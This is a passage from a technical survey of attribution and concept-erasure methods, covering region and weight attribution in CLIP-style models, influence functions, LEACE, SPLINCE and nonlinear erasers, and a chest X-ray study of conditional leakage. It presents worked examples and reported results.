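Switching off a feature can leave the output unchanged even when the network uses that feature. For example, if a network has two horse detectors and outputs "horse" when either is active, switching off only one does not change the output. So although a successful edit shows that a feature can control the output, the model may still use a feature when editing it has no effect.

### Attribution to regions of an image

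Image models allow a different kind of attribution, to parts of the picture. Cluster-based Concept Importance, which Agarwal and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, is the method behind their estimate that backgrounds explain few of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small square patches and computes an embedding for each. The method groups patches with similar embeddings, so that one group might cover the horse and another the grass. It then prevents the encoder from paying attention to one group at a time, in every layer, and measures how far the picture's similarity to the caption falls:

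Δsₖ = s − sₖ

where s is the original similarity and sₖ the similarity with group k blocked. Dividing each drop by the total gives the group's share of the importance. If the similarity is 0.30, and falls to 0.22 without the horse and 0.28 without the grass, the horse gets 0.08/0.10 = 80% and the grass 20%. Blocking attention also avoids painting over part of the picture, which could confuse the model in its own right.

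Agarwal and colleagues tested the method's ranking of pixels by gradually replacing the highest-ranked ones with noise and recording CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall quickly. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method, so the new method was better at finding the regions that CLIP needed.

They also used a segmentation model to outline the object in each picture and compared the outline with the important regions. By this measure, the background caused 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet.

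Blocking a region is an intervention, so a drop in similarity shows that the region contributed to the score, but not which concept in it mattered. If a horse and its saddle fall into the same group, blocking that group cannot show whether CLIP relied on the horse or the saddle. Redundancy can also hide a region's contribution. In a picture with two fire trucks, one may be enough for CLIP, and blocking either would then make little difference.

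### Attribution to weights

Region attribution has to be repeated for every picture, but a model's weights are the same for all of them. In September 2026, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* used this to map the links between concepts in vision transformers, the type of network in many image models. The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It turns the input to part of each layer into sparse features, and then predicts that part's output from the features of the same layer and all earlier ones. The strength of the link from feature s to a later feature t is

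w(s→t) = (Σ d_s) · e_t

where Σ d_s adds up the directions in which s changes the activations in the layers between the two features, and e_t is the direction to which t responds.

When features share directions in superposition, the link w between two features can be large by accident, even if they are hardly ever active together. The researchers therefore multiplied each link by the share of images in which both features are active. A link of 4 between features that are both active in 1% of images becomes 0.04, while a link of 0.5 between features that are both active in 40% becomes 0.2.

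An intervention supports this correction. For 50 ImageNet classes, the researchers took the ten features with the strongest corrected links to each class and fixed them at their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Accuracy fell only to 48% when they chose the features by uncorrected links, and it did not fall when they chose features at random.

The concepts that the method flags as spurious, such as the bird feeder for "hummingbird", have strong links to a class but are rarely active in pictures of it. Interference produces much the same pattern, and the correction reduces interference without removing it, so a concept found this way is only a candidate. The errors that *Spurious Features Everywhere* reported are independent evidence that the bird feeder is spurious.

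The method can also miss unwanted concepts. It labels features "causal" if they have strong links to a class and often appear with it. A chest tube would probably meet both conditions in X-rays of patients already being treated for a collapsed lung, although the model should not rely on the tube.

In the same paper, the researchers tested whether removing features could correct a classifier on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pictured on matching and mismatched backgrounds. They traced which features a CLIP-based classifier used for pictures with land backgrounds and which it used for pictures with water backgrounds. They assumed that the features used for both kinds of picture represented birds and that the rest represented backgrounds, and they fixed the rest at their average values.

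Accuracy on water birds against land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on land birds against land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with sparse autoencoders reached 53–56% on the water birds, and SpLiCE reached 60%. Fixing an equal number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy on these water birds to 22%. These results together show that the chosen features contributed to the errors. The paper gives no results for birds against water, so the correction could have made the classifier worse at recognising land birds there. The correction also requires pictures with known backgrounds, so someone has to suspect the background first.

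### Attribution to training examples

None of these methods shows which training data led the model to learn an association. Researchers can test this directly by removing some of the data, retraining the model and comparing the results. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so they often estimate the effect instead. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) mention several ways to do this in *idSCD*, including influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing one example, and datamodels, which predict a model's output from the examples used to train it.

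The influence-function estimate of how much the penalty on a test case would change if example z were removed is

(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training examples. The two ∇L terms show how the penalties on the test case and on z change with each weight. H describes how sharply the average training penalty curves as the weights move away from their trained values.

Suppose a model with a single weight estimates how often horse photographs show grass. It learns from the five in the example, four of which do, so its estimate is 0.8. Removing the horse on sand and retraining would raise the estimate to 1.0. The influence function approximates this change without retraining. It subtracts the removed photograph's value, 0 for no grass, from the estimate of 0.8 and divides by the five examples, giving a predicted rise of 0.16, to 0.96.

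A single training example has little effect on an association that is common on the web. In the hypothetical captions used earlier, 6,000 of the 20,000 that mention a horse also mention a saddle. Removing one of those 6,000 lowers the share of horse captions that mention a saddle by less than 0.004 percentage points. To explain such an association, researchers have to remove whole groups of examples.

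Gobeajă and colleagues did this with entire datasets. They used three groups of English texts, each containing three to five datasets: writing by non-native speakers, texts labelled by emotion, and medical abstracts. Within each group, they fine-tuned the tiny language model Pythia-14M on all the datasets together, on all but one, and on each one alone. They then scored how strongly every keyword was linked to every class using BEE, the method that compares a classifier's weights with the embeddings of phrases. They used the resulting table of scores as a fingerprint of what the model learned.

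A dataset's contribution can be measured by taking the table of the model trained on everything and subtracting the table of a model trained without that dataset. In every case, the difference matched the missing dataset's table better than any other dataset's table, and a single threshold separated all the correct matches from the incorrect ones. The result held for five random seeds. Since only the training data differed, this is evidence that each dataset caused a recognisable set of associations.

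The researchers also tested a version that needs less computation, which compares a model's table directly with a dataset's, without removing anything. They measured how often a model trained on the dataset scored higher than one that was not, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.98 for the emotion texts, better than existing methods. The advantage was largest for the medical texts, but the researchers had created those datasets by splitting one collection by topic, which gave each a distinctive vocabulary. On the texts by non-native speakers, the method was slightly worse than the best alternative.

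The version that needs less compute only finds a resemblance. Gobeajă and colleagues acknowledge that a model could match a dataset it never saw after training on a similar one. Both versions also compare whole tables, which mix wanted and unwanted associations, so neither traces a particular link to its source. To find out why a model links "nurse" with "female", a developer would have to retrain it without the texts that pair them. Even then, some of the link might survive through other words that appear with both, as the circle of months did.

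## Removing a concept with a linear projection

Concept erasure weakens an unwanted link and takes less compute than retraining on different data. It edits a trained model or its embeddings so that a chosen concept can no longer be read from the embeddings or produced by the model. The simplest erasers use a projection, which removes the embeddings' components along one or more directions and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

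### Linear guardedness

Embeddings linearly guard a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them with a lower average penalty than a constant guess, which gives every example the same probability. This must hold for −ln p and every other convex penalty, meaning one whose curve never bends downwards.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that embeddings guard a concept exactly when every group has the same average embedding. If the concept is gender, recorded as male or female, the average embedding of the women must equal that of the men.

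One half of the proof relies on the penalty being convex. Suppose a linear classifier gives two women scores of 1 and 3, where higher scores mean "female". The penalties are 0.31 and 0.05, which average 0.18. If both women had their average embedding, both would score 2, and the penalty would be 0.13. Because the penalty is convex, replacing everyone's embedding with the average for their gender can never increase the classifier's average penalty. If the two gender averages are equal, everyone now has the same embedding, and the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

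The other half shows that a linear classifier can always exploit a difference between the averages. Start with a constant guess equal to p, the share of women, and give the embedding x a small weight. The slope of the average penalty −ln p with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) = −Cov(x, Z)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average embeddings of women and men, and Z is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Unless the averages are equal, a small step towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the penalty. The formula also shows that equal averages and zero covariance are the same condition.

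In a made-up set of biographies, half the people are nurses and half are professors, and half are women. Let W be 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor, and let the embedding be (W, Z), with one number for profession and one for gender. The two numbers agree 90% of the time, so 45% of the people are female nurses, 45% are male professors, 5% are male nurses and 5% are female professors. The average embedding is (0.9, 1) for women and (0.1, 0) for men, which gives

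Cov(x, Z) = 0.25 × (0.8, 1) = (0.20, 0.25)

To guard gender, a linear eraser has to flatten the embeddings along this direction, which points almost as much towards profession as towards gender.

### From INLP to LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. In the example, the first classifier would use the gender number, and INLP would delete it. But profession still predicts gender 90% of the time, so the second classifier would use the profession number, and INLP would delete that too, leaving nothing.

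RLACE, from 2022, instead trains a projection to hide the concept from a linear classifier that is trained to detect it. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the embeddings of BERT, an early language model, RLACE came close to complete erasure with a small edit, but INLP did not.

Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), needs no trial and error. Among all linear edits that guard the concept, it calculates the one that moves the embeddings by the smallest average squared distance:

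r(x) = x − M⁻¹ Q M (x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average embedding. The matrix M whitens the data by rescaling the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and the directions are uncorrelated. Q then picks out the part of the whitened embedding that lies along the covariance with the concept, which is a single direction for a binary concept. M⁻¹ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original embedding.

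For a binary concept, the formula can be rewritten as

r(x) = x − Cov(x, Z) (ẑ − p) / Var(ẑ)

where ẑ is the best linear estimate of Z from the embedding. In the example, the embedding already contains Z, so ẑ = Z and its variance is 0.25. The gender number becomes 0.5 for everyone, and the profession number becomes

W − 0.8(Z − 0.5)

This is 0.6 for female nurses, 1.4 for male nurses, −0.4 for female professors and 0.4 for male professors. Women now average 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and men average 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the embeddings guard gender. But female nurses and male professors make up 90% of the people, and the gap between these two groups has fallen from 1 to 0.2.

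Earlier methods usually flattened the data at right angles to the direction they removed. In the example, this would move the embeddings by an average squared distance of 0.445, compared with 0.41 for LEACE. LEACE moves them less because whitening accounts for how the two numbers vary together.

A simple rule can still predict gender when gender is guarded. Answering "woman" whenever the new profession number exceeds 0.5 is right 90% of the time. However, a classifier trained to minimise the penalty wouldn't find this rule, because its average penalty is lowest when it gives the profession number no weight. If its score were 10 times the distance above 0.5, it would be confidently wrong about the male nurses and female professors, and its average penalty would be 1.18, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess.

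Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of real biographies from Bias in Bios. A classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only slightly, from 79.3% on the original embeddings to 77.3% on the edited ones. The typical accuracy gap between women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Using LEACE to remove linear information about gender therefore did not by itself make the classifier treat women and men equally.

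### Preserving the task with SPLINCE

LEACE makes the smallest edit without knowing what the embeddings are for, so it may remove information that a task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed SPLINCE to protect a chosen task. (It is unrelated to SpLiCE, the method for describing CLIP embeddings.) If P is the projection and Y the task label, SPLINCE finds the smallest edit that satisfies

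P Cov(x, Z) = 0 and P Cov(x, Y) = Cov(x, Y)

LEACE has only the first constraint, which requires the covariance between the embedding and the concept to be zero. The second requires the covariance between the embedding and the task to stay unchanged. No projection can satisfy both if the two covariances point in the same direction, because it would have to remove that direction and also preserve it.

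In the example, the task is to predict profession, so Y = W. The covariance between the profession number and W starts at 0.25, and LEACE reduces it to 0.09. SPLINCE restores it by stretching what LEACE left, multiplying each distance from 0.5 by 0.25/0.09 = 2.78. The table shows the profession number for each group:

| Group | Share | Original | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
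| Female nurses | 45% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Male nurses | 5% | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Female professors | 5% | 0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Male professors | 45% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

SPLINCE widens the gap between the two common groups from 0.2 to 0.56, but it moves the two rare groups far outside the original range. It also changes the second number in the same proportions, so this number now carries information about profession instead of gender.

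Stretching adds no information, so a new classifier trained on the SPLINCE embeddings could use a weight 2.78 times smaller than one trained on the LEACE embeddings and make the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues proved more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, linear classifiers trained on each without a penalty on weight size make identical predictions. The proof assumes that each classifier has a single best solution. The removed directions alone determine how much linear information about the task is lost.

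SPLINCE can therefore help in only two situations. One is when training includes weight decay or a similar penalty, which discourages the large weights needed for a narrow gap. The other is when nobody retrains the last layer, as is usual with large language models, because an existing layer can't adjust its weights to a compressed signal.

Holstege and colleagues tested the second situation on Llama language models. They tried to erase stereotypical gender, such as the expectation that a nurse is a woman, while preserving factual gender, such as the fact that a waitress is a woman. They concluded that SPLINCE removed stereotypes while keeping the correlated factual information. However, the constraint preserves a covariance across the examples used to fit the projection, so the model's response to individual words could still change.

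### Reading a linearly guarded concept

After LEACE, the profession numbers in the example take four values, which alternate between women and men: −0.4 (woman), 0.4 (man), 0.6 (woman) and 1.4 (man). A classifier that can draw several boundaries along this line will identify everyone's gender correctly. Equalizing the variances wouldn't prevent this, because the variance is already 0.09 for both women and men.

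*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) showed that even a linear classifier can reveal a binary concept that its input linearly guards, if the classifier has more than two classes. For example, a classifier with four classes could divide the line at 0, 0.5 and 1. Anyone who saw the predicted class would then know the person's gender.

The problem is common in practice. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased gender, sycophancy and safety from the activations of 13 language models and trained a new nonlinear probe after each erasure. They allowed each eraser to lower accuracy on a related concept, such as profession when erasing gender, by at most three percentage points. The table shows how far the probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common label. The last column counts the model-concept pairs where this difference was at most half a point,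 out of those where the eraser stayed within the three-point limit.

| Eraser | Points above guessing | Combinations at chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| LEACE, then matching the groups' covariances | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

Early nonlinear erasers calculated new features from the embedding, such as squares and products of its numbers, and then erased the concept linearly from those. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops linear classifiers from recovering the concept from the new features, but nonlinear classifiers can still recover it.

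Obliviator aims to make the embedding statistically independent of the concept, so that no classifier can get any information about the concept from it. It trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure called HSIC, which is higher when examples with similar embeddings also tend to have similar labels. With a suitable definition of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the embeddings and labels are independent. In practice, Akbari and colleagues have to estimate HSIC from a limited number of examples.

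*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which also uses a linear projection but requires more than equal averages. It searches for a projection that makes the whole distribution of embeddings the same for women and men. In the four-group example, LEOPARD would have to delete the profession number, because no other linear projection of that one number could hide its gender differences. Real embeddings have more dimensions, but removing gender can still remove much of the information about profession. On Bias in Bios, a nonlinear probe predicted gender from the original BERT embeddings with 99.4% accuracy, and a second classifier predicted profession with 80.0% accuracy. Keeping 150 dimensions lowered accuracy to 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession. Keeping only 50 lowered both to 54.1%, compared with 53.5% for random guessing of gender.

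MANCE makes many small changes to embeddings instead of deleting whole directions. It trains a nonlinear probe to detect the concept, then moves each embedding to make detection harder, but only along directions in which nearby natural embeddings vary. It retrains the probe every eight rounds because a new probe may detect information that the old one missed. MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then matches the covariances of the groups. When Avitan and colleagues let a similar method move embeddings in any direction, a newly trained probe still scored 9.8 points above guessing. This supports their idea that staying close to natural embeddings limits the damage to other concepts.

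In another test, on the 40 facial attributes in CelebA, MANCE++ stayed within a three-point limit for all 40 when the other concepts were those least correlated with the target, but for only 34 when they were the most correlated. The concept most correlated with "male" was wearing lipstick, with an absolute correlation of about 0.80.

These results are less certain than a proof of linear guardedness. Avitan and colleagues used a small probe, and a stronger one might recover more. They also used the test data to pick each method's best step, which favours methods that produce many versions to choose from.

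CURE, a method by Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), trains a network to filter out shortcuts such as the association between food and positive reviews. The network learns to confuse a fixed concept classifier while letting another network reconstruct the original embedding. CURE raised the F1 score by about 10 points on film reviews and 2 on business reviews. But a newly trained classifier may still find the concept, so confusing one fixed classifier is only a weak guarantee of removal.

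### A guarantee for nonlinear erasure

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler method with a theoretical guarantee in October 2026. A network called an encoder turns each embedding x into a new one, e(x). A second network, the decoder, receives both e(x) and the concept label c and tries to rebuild x. Training minimises

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), c)

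where d is the decoder and λ sets the importance of erasure. Because the decoder already knows the person's gender, the encoder has no need to include it.

Simai and colleagues proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and e(x) is independent of the concept, e(x) contains as much information about the original embedding as any concept-independent version could. The proof assumes that everything in the embedding other than the concept can be described by a quantity independent of the concept. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee perfect reconstruction or independence.

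On BERT embeddings of the biographies, the method of Simai and colleagues lowered the accuracy of predicting gender to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. Simai and colleagues used no profession labels, so such labels do not explain their method's higher profession accuracy.

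Even the ideal guarantee doesn't ensure that the encoder's output is useful for the task without the erased concept. In the four-group example, the encoder could store only whether profession and gender agree. They agree for 90% of women and 90% of men, so this fact is independent of gender. Given the person's gender, the decoder could work out the profession and rebuild the embedding perfectly, so the encoder would meet both conditions. But someone who saw only the encoder's output could do no better than guess the profession, because nurses and professors are equally common whether the two agree or not.

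### Erasure as a way to detect entanglement

Researchers also erase concepts to test whether a model uses them. In amnesic probing, they remove a concept from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its main task (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*). If it does, the concept was probably relevant. This conclusion is only as reliable as the eraser, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues note that INLP also makes random changes to the activations.

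Belrose and colleagues showed that the choice of eraser can change which layers of a model appear to rely on a concept. They removed information about parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from one layer of BERT at a time. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Using INLP alone, researchers might have concluded that BERT relied on parts of speech mainly in its middle layers.

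They then erased parts of speech from every layer of several language models. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. SAL, an older projection method, guards the concept but doesn't correct for correlations within the embedding. The table gives the average penalty in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
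| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| No model, token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The random control shows that removing a few random directions does not do this much harm. Belrose and colleagues took the results as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on parts of speech. They attributed SAL's larger effect to collateral damage, the loss of information that the erasure was not meant to remove. LEACE probably caused some too, because Pythia 12B then predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies that ignores context. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should do better than that.

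Erasing a concept can change a model's output even when the model uses only a correlated concept, and random controls can't detect this. Suppose a model scores people for nursing jobs using only the profession number in the four-group example. Erasing gender with LEACE still lowers the score of every female nurse from 1 to 0.6 and raises that of every male professor from 0 to 0.4, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model discriminates by gender. Removing a random direction from an embedding with hundreds of dimensions would hardly change the scores, because few random directions point towards profession, so the control would seem to support that conclusion.

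Erasing a concept linearly may have no effect even when the model uses that concept, because later layers are nonlinear and can recover the information about it that LEACE leaves behind.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, turn erasure into a score for how strongly two concepts interact:

1 − m(Y after erasing Z) / m(Y before)

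Here m measures how much better a probe predicts concept Y than a constant guess does. A score of 0 means erasing Z leaves Y as readable as before, and 1 means it makes Y unreadable. Separating concepts with these scores before applying existing erasers raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points, while the erased concepts stayed about as hard to read.

However, the score has the same weakness as amnesic probing when used to detect entanglement. In the example, a linear probe initially explains all the variance in profession. After LEACE removes gender, it explains 36%, so the interaction score is 0.64. This is the square of the 0.8 correlation between profession and gender in the biographies. The embedding stores the two concepts in separate numbers, so the score reflects the choice of examples, not any overlap in the representation.

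A balanced sample would avoid the false alarm. If the researcher fitted LEACE to equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors, the covariance with gender would be (0, 0.25). LEACE would then change only the gender number, the job scores would stay the same, and Pont and Garth's score would be 0. But it is difficult to find enough male nurses and female professors, and to know in advance that profession is the concept to balance.

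## What removal costs when the concept and the task are correlated

Developers often have to erase a concept using data in which it is correlated with the task. In the biographies example, where 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the professors are men, LEACE cut the gap between female nurses and male professors from 1 to 0.2. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proved that any edit that hides gender from linear classifiers both across all the biographies and within each profession also removes the linear signal for profession.

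A hospital or company may share embeddings for one task and want recipients to learn as little else as possible. If the task label is profession, a recipient who knows someone's profession can already guess their gender correctly 90% of the time, which He and colleagues call imputation. No edit to the embedding can prevent that. The embedding may also distinguish women from men in the same profession. This is an example of conditional leakage, the information about an erased concept that remains among cases with the same task label.

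In the example, LEACE leaves the most conditional leakage possible. The edited profession number is W − 0.8(Z − 0.5). Anyone who knows a person's profession, W, can subtract it, which leaves −0.4 for every woman and 0.4 for every man.

### Why the goals conflict

The proof starts by splitting the covariance between the embedding x and gender into a part within professions and a part between them:

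Cov(x, Z) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Here q is the share of nurses, c₁ is the covariance between embedding and gender among nurses, ρ₁ is the share of women among nurses, and m₁ is the nurses' average embedding. The symbols c₀, ρ₀ and m₀ stand for the same quantities for professors.

For the original embeddings, c₀ and c₁ are both (0, 0.09), because people in the same profession differ only in the gender number. The average embeddings are (1, 0.9) for nurses and (0, 0.1) for professors, so the part between professions is 0.25 × 0.8 × (1, 0.8) = (0.20, 0.16). The two parts add up to (0.20, 0.25), the covariance that LEACE had to remove.

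Suppose that an edited embedding has to meet three conditions:

- It linearly guards gender among all the people, so the total covariance is zero.
- It linearly guards gender among nurses and among professors, so c₀ and c₁ are zero.
- It keeps a linear signal for profession, so m₁ and m₀ differ.

If c₀ and c₁ are zero, only the part between professions is left. That part is nonzero if m₁ and m₀ differ and the professions have different shares of women, so the total is nonzero too. An edit can meet any two of the three conditions, but not all of them.

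LEACE does not keep gender information out of the profession number within each profession. It leaves an average profession number of 0.68 for nurses and 0.32 for professors, so the between-profession part of the covariance with gender is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.072. The within-profession part must then be −0.072, because the two parts must sum to zero. Male and female nurses originally had the same profession number, so LEACE has added gender information that the number did not carry beyond profession itself. SPLINCE restores the difference between the averages to 1, which makes the within-profession part even larger in magnitude, at −0.2.

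This derivation uses only averages, so it applies only to linear classifiers. He and colleagues also proved a version for erasers that, like Obliviator, aim to make the embedding fully independent of the concept. If such an eraser succeeds, any score that still helps to predict the task must depend on the concept among cases with the same task label. Both results are for binary tasks and concepts.

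### Which comparisons become harder

After LEACE, a nurse and a professor of the same gender are still 1 apart. A male nurse and a female professor are 1.8 apart, but a female nurse and a male professor are only 0.2 apart. If we pick a nurse and a professor at random, there is an 81% chance that the nurse is female and the professor is male.

The profession number would still be higher for every nurse than for every professor, but real embeddings are noisy. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution and a gap of 1 means the nurse scores higher in 90% of pairs. With a gap of 0.2, the nurse scores higher in 60% of pairs, and with a gap of 1.8, in 99%. Over all pairs, the share in which the nurse scores higher falls from 90% to 66%. This share is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

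He and colleagues derived a formula that predicts this loss before anyone erases anything. If the task is equally easy for women and men, the AUROC for pairs that fit the association is

Φ( (1 − β)Δ / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the original gap divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and β is the share of nurses among women minus the share among men. In the example, β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so only a fifth of the gap survives.

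### Erasing within each task label

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), an alternative to LEACE, applies the LEACE calculation to the difference between a person's gender label and the average for their profession, with a separate target for each profession. Unlike LEACE, it does not guard the concept across the whole population. Fitting it requires both gender and profession labels, but the resulting single projection works on new embeddings without labels.

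In the example, TC-LEACE leaves the profession number unchanged and replaces the gender number with 0.1 + 0.8W. This is 0.9 for every nurse and 0.1 for every professor, so all nurses share one embedding and all professors share another. A recipient can still guess gender with 90% accuracy, but only by inferring it from profession.

Conditioning on the task label predates TC-LEACE. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), for example, used it while training a network, whereas TC-LEACE edits finished embeddings. Conditioning suits a developer who accepts the association between task and concept and wants to hide everything else about the concept. It would not suit a recruiter who wants a score for nursing jobs to have the same average for women and men, because the recruiter's problem is the association itself.

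### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube. A pneumothorax was visible in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without.

The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The researchers fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained attackers to detect tubes in the edited embeddings of a second group, and tested everything on a third. The table gives AUROCs. For the third and fourth rows, the researchers trained both a linear and a nonlinear attacker and used the one that did better on separate validation data.

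| What a classifier tries to detect | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, diagnosis not given | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's performance by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042 with almost the same conditional leakage. However, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes fairly well after either edit.

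The nonlinear probe lost only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of the information about pneumothorax was still in the embeddings. LEACE had mainly stopped linear classifiers from using it. A hospital whose partners train small neural networks on the embeddings would lose little, but an attacker could also train one to try to recover the removed concept.

The AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis shows that the LEACE embeddings reveal information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. Two common checks would have missed this conditional leakage. The first is a linear probe for the tube, which can't detect the leakage on the data used to fit LEACE because LEACE guarantees a score of exactly 0.5 there. The second compares the attacker with imputation, which predicts the tube from the diagnosis alone. Imputation achieves an AUROC of 0.886, while the attacker achieves 0.804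 from the LEACE embeddings, so this check would suggest that the embeddings reveal nothing extra. It also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, because TC-LEACE deliberately keeps the link between tube and diagnosis.

Some of the original probe's accuracy came from using the tube as a shortcut, and losing that part might be an improvement. Comparing patients who had an untreated pneumothorax with patients who had neither a pneumothorax nor a tube shows whether the erasers also removed useful information. Both did, since the linear probe's AUROC on this comparison fell from 0.886 to 0.808 with LEACE and 0.854 with TC-LEACE. For patients whose pneumothorax had been treated, the AUROC against the same control group fell from 0.949 to 0.614 with LEACE and 0.887 with TC-LEACE. LEACE had reversed the shortcut, so a tube made a pneumothorax harder to detect.

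The linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, although TC-LEACE is designed to stop it. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which left about 100 to estimate one of the directions to remove. In a later analysis, the researchers fitted both erasers on the embeddings they released. After TC-LEACE, the linear attacker then scored 0.502 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.483 among those with one, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. This analysis is better evidence for the theorem than the main experiment because it removes most of the error from fitting on one group of patients and testing on another.

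Another method, orthogonalization, subtracts the average effect of the tube from the embedding of every patient who has one. This made conditional leakage worse, raising a nonlinear attacker's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. To see how this can happen, suppose a biography's embedding contains only the profession number W, which averages 0.8 more for women than for men. Subtracting 0.8 from every woman's number gives female nurses 0.2 and leaves male nurses at 1, although both previously had the same embedding.

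The X-ray results come from one hospital and one pair of labels, and the researchers had explored these data before they fixed their hypotheses. Two other image models gave similar results. TC-LEACE again cut the linear loss by about three quarters, but the AUROC for conditional leakage was about 0.02 higher than with LEACE.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To see how the results depend on the strength of the association, He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs with four image models, including CLIP. The association β ranged in size from 0 to 0.68 and was strongest between smiling and high cheekbones. The researchers kept the photographs for the main test sealed until they had fixed their hypotheses, which they had not done with the X-rays.

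After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label detected the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the image model. LEACE removed less than a tenth of the conditional leakage. The formula predicted the linear probe's loss from the original embeddings, explaining 92–96% of the variation between pairs of attributes.

The experiment did not confirm TC-LEACE's main predicted advantage over LEACE, a lower linear probe loss on comparisons between people who differ in the erased attribute. The loss averaged 0.011–0.014 with LEACE and 0.004–0.007 with TC-LEACE, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for twelve tests.

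Most of the pairs were only weakly associated, so LEACE did little damage that TC-LEACE could avoid. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused. In the weakest third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. TC-LEACE therefore seems worth using only when the association is strong, although the comparison between thirds was descriptive and not one of the planned tests.

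### Limits that apply to every eraser

These experiments used linear erasers, but some limits hold for any method. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved that if predictions are independent of a concept such as gender, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least the difference between the two groups' true rates of the predicted outcome.

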